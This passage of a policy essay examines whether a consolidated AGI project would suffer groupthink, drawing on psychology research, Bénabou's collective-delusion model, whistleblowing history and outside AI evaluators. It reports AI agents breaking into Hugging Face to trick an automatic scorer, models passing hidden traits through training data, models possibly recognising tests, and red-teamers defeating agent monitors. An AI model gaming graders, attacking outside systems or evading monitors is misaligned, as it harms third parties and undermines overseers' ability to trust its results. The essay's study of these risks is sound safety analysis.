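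Outside decision-making, closeness seems to help a little. Another meta-analysis from Mullen's laboratory, *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, found a small but statistically significant positive link between cohesiveness and performance. In the company teams that Choi and Kim studied, the groupthink symptoms associated with success, which they labelled "group identity", were also associated with fewer decision defects, at a correlation of −0.41. A project director who tried to prevent groupthink by keeping staff from becoming friends would probably do more harm than good.

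### What held Nixon's men together

The argument over Watergate also centred on the difference between liking fellow members and being proud to belong. Raven thought loyalty to Nixon and the wish to be on the inside held the group together, while Janis thought its inner five had got on well. They disagreed in particular about the White House counsel, John Dean. Raven thought Dean was on bad terms with Nixon's two closest aides, H. R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, while Janis thought he was on good terms with both when they made the crucial decisions. Raven and Janis may have been describing different months. By April 1973 Dean was talking to prosecutors, and on the 30th Nixon dismissed him and announced that Haldeman and Ehrlichman were resigning.

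Raven's kind of cohesion is more likely in a merged AGI project. The project would bring together officials and the staff of companies that had competed for years, and some of these people have fallen out before. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 after disputes with OpenAI's leadership. Members of the project might dislike their new colleagues and still badly want to stay, because no other job would give them access to the most capable systems in the world.

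Going by Mullen and colleagues, this should be less dangerous than friendship. However, none of the student groups had anyone like Nixon, whose favour decided who stayed inside. And if, as Janis replied to Raven, only the handful who decide count as the group, a quarrelsome project of several thousand people could still have a very close decision group, for instance if the founders of one company ended up running it.

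### Members who object out of loyalty

Janis assumed that the members most attached to a group would be the least willing to disturb it. Packer (2009) tested this by asking whether people would voice a concern about their group in public. Among members who identified strongly with the group, those with serious private concerns voiced them whether or not they expected others to agree. Packer had set out the idea a year earlier in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, which distinguished people who break with a group's norms to change them from those who do so because they have stopped caring.

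*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies supporting the idea that strongly attached members will dissent to help their group. In one, such members remembered disagreeing for the good of the group. In two experiments, they became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm them personally. The last study measured what people actually said in what they believed was an online chat room.

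An alignment researcher who was proud of the project might therefore be the most likely to warn that it was about to make a terrible mistake. There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, *Voices of Loyal Members* (2025), a paper on employees who speak up, notes that strongly attached people tend to hold higher status, which gives them confidence, so the result may not apply to a junior analyst. Second, Packer's loyal dissenters had already recognised that something was wrong. A project's staff might not, and the economist Roland Bénabou has a theory of why.

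### A shared delusion with no pressure to agree

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, built a mathematical model in which everyone in an organisation can end up ignoring the same bad news, even if the members don't like each other, don't punish dissent and don't copy one another. It only requires that their outcomes are tied together and that they would rather feel hopeful about the future than dread it.

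Each member either presses on with a joint project, written *e* = 1, at a personal cost *c*, or stops, *e* = 0. Later each receives

θ × [α*e* + (1 − α)*ē*],

where *ē* is the average effort of the others and θ is what the project turns out to be worth. The number α is the part of a member's result that depends on his own work, so 1 − α is the part that depends on his colleagues.

Before they choose, all the members see the same news. With probability *q* it is good, and θ has the high value θ_H. Otherwise it is bad, and θ has the low value θ_L. If θ_L is negative, as it may be, the project does damage and everyone would be better off if it stopped. A member can accept bad news or deny it by explaining it away or putting it out of his mind, which may take a small mental effort, *m*. While he waits for the result, he enjoys expecting a good one or suffers from expecting a bad one, and *s*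 measures how much this matters to him. The number δ discounts what comes later.

Denial has a limit because a member who knows that he tends to forget bad news cannot fully trust his memory of good news. He can trust it completely only if he never denies bad news. If he always denies it, he still believes that the project is sound with his initial probability, *q*.

The temptation to deny bad news depends on how a colleague's denial affects everyone else. If θ_L is positive, a colleague who ignores the news and keeps working still does the others some good, which makes the truth easier to accept. If θ_L is negative, every colleague who keeps working makes the real prospects worse. Accepting the news then also means accepting the damage those colleagues are about to do, so denial becomes more tempting as more people engage in it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

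As an invented example, suppose the news is bad, denial costs nothing, and *q* = 0.8, θ_H = 10, θ_L = −10, α = 0.2, *c* = δ = 1, and *s* = 0.25.

If everyone else accepts the news, they all stop working. A member who also accepts it gets 0. If he alone denies it, he loses 1 through his effort and 2 through the harm his own work does (0.2 × −10), but gains 2.5 from expecting a result of 10 in the meantime (0.25 × 10). His total is −0.5, so he does better to accept the news.

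If everyone else denies the news, they all press on. A member who accepts it loses 8 through their work (0.8 × −10) and another 2 from dreading that loss while he waits, for a total of −10. If he joins in the denial, he loses 1 through his own effort and 10 at the end. But while he waits, he thinks the project is probably sound, and that hope adds 0.25 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), or 1.5. His total is −9.5, so he is better off denying the news.

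| | He accepts the news | He denies it | Better for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else accepts the news | 0 | −0.5 | Accept |
| Everyone else denies it | −10 | −9.5 | Deny |

The same people with the same news can settle into either pattern and stay in it, because nobody gains by changing alone. They stop and lose nothing in the realistic pattern, but each of them loses 9.5 in the deluded one. The result depends on how much of each member's result comes from the others' work. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.2, half of each member's result would come from his own work, and accepting the news would be better for him whatever the others did.

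Bénabou also considers organisations in which some people's mistakes harm the others more than the others' mistakes harm them. A manager who misreads the market can put a worker out of a job, while a worker who tries too hard does the manager little harm. Over part of the range he analyses, subordinates in such a hierarchy come to share the leader's realism or denial, and the leader hardly responds to theirs. An AGI project's director could therefore spread a delusion without stating a preference in a meeting.

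The model shows what is possible, but it can't be used to predict which pattern a given group will fall into, and nobody has measured *s* for AI researchers. It also assumes that everyone sees the same news, which compartmentalisation would prevent. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market. He cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about their own IQ scores, and Cheng and colleagues' study of the American housing bubble. In that study, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts of unrelated companies, to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. This suggests that they believed in the product they were selling.

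### No rival employer

Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures with a large upside, a small chance of disaster and few ways for members to get out. AGI developers believe their work has the first two features, and a merger would add the third.

The numerical example leaves out resignation. Suppose a member who accepted the bad news could move to a rival laboratory, losing 3 in pay and wasted effort. He would prefer that to losing 9.5, and so would each of his colleagues, so the deluded pattern could not last. A consolidated project would have no rival for him to join. Under the MAGIC plan, the member states would enforce a ban on other developers, and Aschenbrenner expects the staff of his merged project to have less freedom to leave. People could still go to universities or other industries, but they would give up the work they had built their careers on.

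Moving to a rival employer can save a researcher's income and reputation if her project turns out badly, but it can't protect her from a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, which nobody can escape by changing jobs. So competition between laboratories probably does little to weaken denial of the largest risk. Competition matters more for smaller admissions, such as accepting that an alignment method does not work after a company has spent two years on it.

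Rival employers have given AI staff power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within the week. The threat worked only because Microsoft wanted the employees. A share sale that would have made many of them rich was also at risk, so we can't tell from the letter whether they acted out of loyalty to Altman, belief in the company or a desire for money. The reason matters little in Bénabou's model, because each of these ties a person's prospects to the group.

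### Letters, resignations and agreements to keep quiet

Staff at today's laboratories have become much more willing to criticise the industry in public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI's dangers. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. By Townhall's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026.

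A hundredfold increase in two years is evidence against the view that the elite cannot see its own risks. But signing the later letter took less courage. Its signatories wanted the whole industry to slow down together, did not accuse their own employers of anything, and were writing after a widely reported accident. A researcher who believes that her own team's safety case is wrong has to criticize colleagues by name, with no public disaster to point to.

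Some dissenters have given up their jobs. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Both men criticised decisions that their colleagues had accepted, which Janis's theory says members of such groups rarely do. But nobody knows how many others came to have doubts and kept quiet.

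For some years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May 2024. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

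The episode supports Bénabou's theory better than Janis's. A contract and a large sum of money explain the silence without any push for harmony. From outside, the silence looked like agreement, and outsiders can misjudge a group's unity in this way for years. The rules have since improved a little. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop the employees who handle critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and a state law cannot release anyone from federal secrecy rules.

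### Dissent under a clearance

A secret project would not need to pay its staff to keep quiet, because people with an American security clearance sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life, and leaking classified information can be a crime. After Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War to newspapers in 1971, he faced up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary of his psychiatrist's office by men working for Nixon's White House.

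Some of today's dissent could survive. A cleared researcher could sign a letter saying only that the industry should slow down, since that reveals no secrets. But she could not give her reasons if they rested on classified results, and a public that had never heard of the system would have little cause to listen. She could also resign, but she would have to leave almost as quietly as Rotblat left Los Alamos.

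The history of the hydrogen bomb shows that insiders can dissent strongly and still be overruled. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, met in secret to consider a crash programme to build the weapon. The eight who attended had worked together for years, and all of them advised against it. Their advice was unwelcome, and Truman went ahead three months later.

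In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges mostly concerned his old Communist associations but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who had wanted the bomb, testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. In June 1954 the commission voted four to one to withdraw the clearance. The case is not a pure example of punished dissent, because the majority said they did not hold his advice against him, and he had lied to security officers during the war. Scientists who watched it could still conclude that advising against a weapon was dangerous. In 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision and called the process flawed.

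The comparison also suggests that a project's first disagreements might be its most honest. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers spoke before anyone had suffered for giving such advice.

### The same training, the same mistakes

Clearances would also limit who could join, because the United States normally grants them only to its citizens, and many leading researchers in American laboratories come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. A national project that excluded most of the researchers with Chinese first degrees would be more uniform than the companies it replaced, and more so if it also sidelined safety advocates, as the company in *AI 2027* does.

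Studies of real decisions disagree about whether similarity among members is harmful, but it matters for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on any theory of groups. The review article *Making better decisions in groups* explains that pooling judgments works because different people's errors cancel out, and that people with similar experience tend to make the same errors, so adding more of them soon stops helping.

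A standard statistical formula shows how quickly. If *n* people make equally reliable estimates of something, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) people whose errors are independent. The table gives the result for three group sizes.

| Reviewers | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Some shared errors (ρ = 0.25) | Many shared errors (ρ = 0.6) |
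|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 300 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.25, the 300 researchers of a well-staffed project would count as about four independent ones, and hiring thousands more would add almost nothing. The formula applies to averaged estimates, not to finding a particular flaw, where one person who notices it can be enough. Nobody knows the real correlation. The last row matters because human researchers would be only part of the project's staff.

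### Copies of a few models

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. If this trend continues, most of the researchers checking a future system could be copies of a few earlier ones. Experiments suggest that such copies can converge on a wrong answer, even though Janis's mechanism should not affect them because they would have no careers to protect or friends to disappoint.

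In 2025 Li, Naito and Shirado gave groups of language-model agents hidden-profile puzzles like the one Stasser and Titus had given students. They used 65 tasks and 15 models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time, but groups that had to pool the facts did so only about 30 per cent of the time. The agents tended to settle on whatever the shared evidence favoured without asking what the others might know. Larger groups did worse, and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better together.

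Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had models debate the answers to test questions. The models' accuracy sometimes fell as the debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. This looks like conformity, but the models that changed their answers may instead have been persuaded by bad arguments.

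Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied a milder case, in which there was no right answer. They repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of up to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored if the names matched. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole population came to use one name. Some populations leaned towards particular names even when the agents had shown no preference among them when tested individually. Testing one copy of a model may therefore not show what many copies will do together.

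Models can also share mistakes without communicating. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about 33 per cent of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were especially alike, even when different companies had built them. A merger would therefore reduce variety somewhat less than the number of companies suggests, since their models already resemble one another, and building better models may not make their errors less alike.

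A single family of models has a further weakness, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. They made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers that didn't mention animals. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. Before the training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time, and afterwards it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share an origin. If one model prepares the training data for its successor, it might pass on a harmful trait in the same way, and a reviewer reading the data would see nothing wrong.

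These experiments used outdated models on short tasks, mostly without a human in charge. Copies also have an advantage over people, because a researcher can ask a thousand of them the same question without any of them hearing the others' answers. That removes any pressure to conform, but not the errors the copies already have.

The same problem affects any project that uses its models to judge its models. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

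## Could a project be designed to meet fewer of the conditions?

Janis thought leaders could prevent groupthink, and he ended his book with nine recommendations for doing so. He offered them as ideas to test, because he expected side effects such as long debates during a crisis and ill feeling among colleagues.

### Janis's nine recommendations

| Recommendation | Evidence | Would secrecy permit it? |
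|---|---|---|
| The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism himself | One favourable experiment | Yes |
| The leader holds back his own preference at the start | Members mention more facts, but nobody has shown that they decide better | Yes |
| Separate groups under different leaders study the same question | Hardly tested | Yes, with more risk of leaks |
| The group sometimes splits into subgroups, which then compare results | The missile crisis | Yes |
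| Members talk the question over with trusted associates and report back | Hardly tested | Only if the associates have clearances |
| Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the members | Some support from one study and one company | Only if the experts have clearances |
| One member acts as devil's advocate and argues against the favoured plan | Better than seeking consensus, worse than real dissent | Yes |
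| The group studies a rival's warning signals and possible intentions | Hardly tested | Yes |
| After a provisional decision, a "second-chance" meeting airs any remaining doubts | Hardly tested | Yes |

Secrecy gets in the way mainly when a recommendation brings in outsiders. Unfortunately, outsiders are the remedy for insulation.

In the experiment on critics, Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) had some groups make a poster together, which got them used to agreeing, and others debate a policy proposal, which got them used to criticising. All the groups then worked on a hidden profile like those of Stasser and Titus, and the groups used to criticising made better decisions. A director could encourage the same habit with little effort, though a habit formed in one afternoon may not last through months of pressure.

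The second-chance meeting would also be easy to add. Janis liked a story about Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who postponed a decision because everyone in the room agreed with it and he wanted to give them time to find disagreement. An AGI project could bar training runs from starting in the week the group approves them.

Janis recommended that decision groups study the intentions of rival governments. A group could study its own AI system's intentions in the same way. If the system had passed every test, the members could list the possible reasons, including that it had recognised the tests, and ask what evidence would distinguish between them.

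The United States tried parallel groups in 1976. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let an outside panel called Team B study the same secret evidence on the Soviet Union as the agency's own analysts. Its members, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, already held hawkish views and concluded that the CIA had underestimated the danger. Later evidence showed that they had exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. The panel found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to track submarines without sound, but suggested that such a system might already exist in secret. Newspapers reported on the exercise before the end of the year.

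A secret project could therefore get a second opinion, at some risk of leaks. But whoever picks the second team can often predict its answer, so a president in a hurry could pick one that was sure to find the system safe.

### Appointed critics and real ones

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students solve a company's problem. Some groups sought consensus, while in others half the members criticised the other half's plan, a form of devil's advocacy. The devil's advocacy groups made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. This may explain why leaders seldom keep a devil's advocate for long.

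The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that people respond to an assigned critic as they do to a colleague who sincerely disagrees. She and her colleagues tested this in two studies published in 2001. In one, a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking, while a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. In the other, the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her assigned argument, knew that she disagreed, or did not know her real view. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than the devil's advocate in all three cases.

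Even an advocate who believed her own argument did worse once she had been given the role, perhaps because her colleagues could attribute her persistence to it. However, Nemeth's team measured the ideas people produced, not whether groups with a sincere dissenter decide correctly.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested people more like real decision-makers, 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group asked to read material supporting its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced the bias towards supporting material more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made members less confident.

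In a larger hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite almost never found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found him much more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the facts for longer. Disagreement does not always help, though, and it had not helped the students in Stasser and Titus's earlier study.

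These results make staffing more important than assigning roles in an AGI project. A project that has sidelined its doubters cannot replace them by asking a believer to play one. It would do better to give a seat and a vote to someone who already thinks the alignment methods will fail. A secret project can do this, provided its security officers do not treat worry about AI as a sign of disloyalty.

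After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up an official critic, a small office whose job was to argue against the prevailing assessment. The office still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. That one failure does not show that the office is useless, since the service is secret and outsiders never hear about any mistakes the office prevented.

### Answering to someone whose view is unknown

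In an experiment by Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld, accountable groups took fewer risks and shared influence more evenly. The researchers studied accountability because a group's members can hide behind a joint decision. They compared groups whose members would each answer for their own part with groups that would answer collectively. But groups that take fewer risks don't always make better decisions, and the participants were students who knew that the experiment would soon be over.

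Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it often makes people defend themselves instead of thinking harder. It works best when people know about it before they form an opinion, and when they must answer to someone who is well informed, who cares how they reached the decision, and whose view they don't know. Otherwise they tend to say what that person wants to hear.

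The leaders of a national AGI project would answer to a president whose view they knew and who would probably judge them by results. According to Lerner and Tetlock, that kind of accountability would do little good and might do harm. An auditor who had not taken a position and who asked for each member's reasoning would fit the research better. A secret project could have such an auditor, provided the auditor held a security clearance.

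### Rules for a single project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse turns several of these ideas into rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. She names three priorities for the project's leaders: keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

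The most important of her seven safety features for groupthink is a board with legal power to stop the project. The technical team would have to present a safety case at set checkpoints, such as before a training run or before staff begin to use a new model. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board approved, so the burden of proof would fall on the people who wanted to continue. The board members would be civilian experts on catastrophic AI risk, perhaps from independent safety groups.

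Her rules for dissent borrow from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The objector could stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case, and could appeal. Any technical employee could also halt a training run immediately, which she compares to the cord that Toyota workers pull to stop the production line. Extending the halt would need approval from people higher up.

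A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint but would not decide how to respond, because people who have to manage a risk may be tempted to play it down. The remaining features are an internal audit office, a division to track rivals and prepare for diplomacy, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research.

Nearly all of this could be done in a secret project, since the board, auditors and review panels could hold clearances. However, Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's. If the project kept to her standard, it would probably have to pause. A board that had seen six pauses while China advanced would face great pressure to accept a weaker case.

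The board's independence would also depend on who could remove its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much as presidents appoint NRC commissioners, with the Senate's approval. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. If a president could do the same to the AGI board, its members would know his view and that they might lose their seats for disagreeing.

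Kokotajlo's measures would do more to end insulation. In his post for the AI Futures Project, he wants companies to publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, though not to the weights. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the project's claims.

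As Kokotajlo points out, secrecy rules out these measures. He grants that they would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks leaders exaggerate the harm, because China will find out most of it anyway and a safety case would not help it race faster. He may be right about the safety case, but if ten thousand people could query an unreleased model, some of them could train their own models to imitate its answers. He also concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, so his plan addresses the group's insulation but leaves its leader as directive as before.

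Review rules for an international project are less developed. The MAGIC consortium's proposers want member states to jointly support a highly secure laboratory, which would admit more governments but still keep out most critics. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose separating the builder from the regulator, with an international commission setting limits on AI development and a tribunal settling disputes.

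Older institutions show what such rules can achieve. Under Intelsat's first agreement, in 1964, the United States held about 61 per cent of the votes but needed partners holding another 12.5 points to decide major questions. A similar rule would force an American director of an AGI project to persuade some of the partners. In 2008, CERN faced public fears that its new collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A group of physicists, mostly CERN staff, published the argument that cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. CERN's outside scientific advisers reviewed the argument, and any physicist could check it. An AGI project could publish a safety case in the same way only if the case did not depend on secret details of how the system works.

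### Outside reviewers in today's laboratories

AI companies have begun to try outside review, mostly with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside four competing companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Each company let METR use its best internal models. The terms were often restrictive. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

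In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Anthropic's arrangement began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

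METR has the best terms of any of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on a lower tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule against evaluators holding shares in the company they evaluate, but other conflicts are possible. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published a letter arguing against this kind of tie.

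OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms are in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and they are narrower than Anthropic's:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will ask whether models could secretly work against their makers.
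- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He thinks the agreements are worth having but fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an investigation is not independent when the company chooses which staff the investigators may meet.

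The rules on conversations between employees and assessors matter most for groupthink. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But a junior analyst with one strange result is even less likely to mention it to an assessor who has to involve her employer first.

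In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may also make the remaining staff more careful with visitors.

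Reviewers have still found things that the companies missed. METR lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's system for monitoring its own agents, and they found new weaknesses each time. One was at Anthropic in March, and the other was at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Whether a system has such a weakness is a question of fact, and a small group of outsiders can be right about it when a large staff is wrong.

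Competition helped bring this about. Altman made his pledge in reply to Amodei's, and critics now compare Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's. A single project would face no pressure from a rival with better terms.

### Three investigators and 1,200 agents

The July break-in gave outsiders their first chance to examine a serious AI accident from inside the company responsible. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It then invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

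Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI. They were originally given two, and OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI let them read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

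Their access had large gaps. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July. The activity that led to the break-in had begun in May. They could not question the prototype model that led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

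Even so, the investigators corrected the usual explanation of the attack. They found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to the cybersecurity test, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers as honest work. Journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. A company that believed them might have protected its answer files and left the scorer exposed.

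Three people could not read everything that 1,200 agents had written, so they gave much of the analysis to AI models, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. There is no evidence that it lied to them, but reviewers who have to use a project's own models are less independent than they appear.

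The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board independently investigates plane crashes and does not need the airline's invitation to do so.

A secret national project could permit such an investigation if the investigators had clearances, but it could hardly let them publish the report. It might also have no break-in to investigate. Hugging Face, an outside company, noticed the attack and announced it, but if agents misbehaved inside a sealed site, they would harm no outsider who would have reason to complain.

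### Seven conditions, four kinds of project

The table compares today's laboratories and three possible projects against Janis's conditions. The national project with outside review would have a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, plus evaluators on roughly the terms METR has at Anthropic. "Met" means the arrangement entails the condition. "Avoidable" means the project could avoid the condition with well-chosen rules. "Unknown" means the condition depends on people or events nobody can foresee.

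| Condition | Support in tests | Competing laboratories | Secret national project | National project with outside review | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Insulation | Little tested, stronger in case studies | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Directive leadership | Best supported, for narrowing discussion | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Avoidable |
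| No methodical procedure | Fair, mainly from real decisions | Partly met | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Similarity among members | Mixed | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| External threat | Weak alone, some harm in groups with a shared identity | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Low self-esteem | Hardly tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Consolidating in secret adds most to two conditions that today's laboratories only partly meet, insulation and similarity among members. Security clearances would restrict whom staff could talk to and who could join. Outside reviewers would weaken both conditions but not remove them, because reviewers would need clearances themselves and many come from the same small community as the people they review. METR now disputes redactions in public, which might become a crime once the government, not a company, decided what was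 secret.

The laboratories already face a threat, since they race one another as well as China, and a national project would still face competition from China. The laboratories' leaders also have strong public preferences. In a national project, staff would know what the president wanted even if the director stayed silent in meetings or a review board was in place. The international project could avoid this problem by dividing authority among governments, unless one member paid for nearly everything.

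Consolidation might help with procedure. The companies' safety rules vary widely. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic highest and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies can also loosen their rules when a competitor gets ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing, with no careless domestic competitor to undercut it. The secret project could adopt good procedures as easily as the open one, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it followed them.

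A merged project's cohesion is hard to predict because it depends on who the members are. Some of today's companies have close, proud leadership groups, while others argue in public. Whether the members would have low self-esteem can't be predicted either. The accidents of 2026 might have lowered some laboratories' confidence, but later successes could restore it. For the international project, the threat depends on whether China is a member or the competitor.

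Adding up the cells would be a mistake, since groups with similar counts have decided very differently. The conditions that consolidation adds are also not the best supported ones. Directive leadership, which has the best experimental support, is already present in the laboratories. Of the four projects, only the international one would have a good chance of avoiding it.

### A council that cannot decide

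An international project could instead fail because its members disagree too much. Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne call this "polythink" in *The Polythink Syndrome* (2016). In their account, group members hold so many different opinions, often because they represent different institutions or know different things, that they quarrel, leak, fail to share information and settle for a plan nobody fully supports. Sometimes they make no decision.

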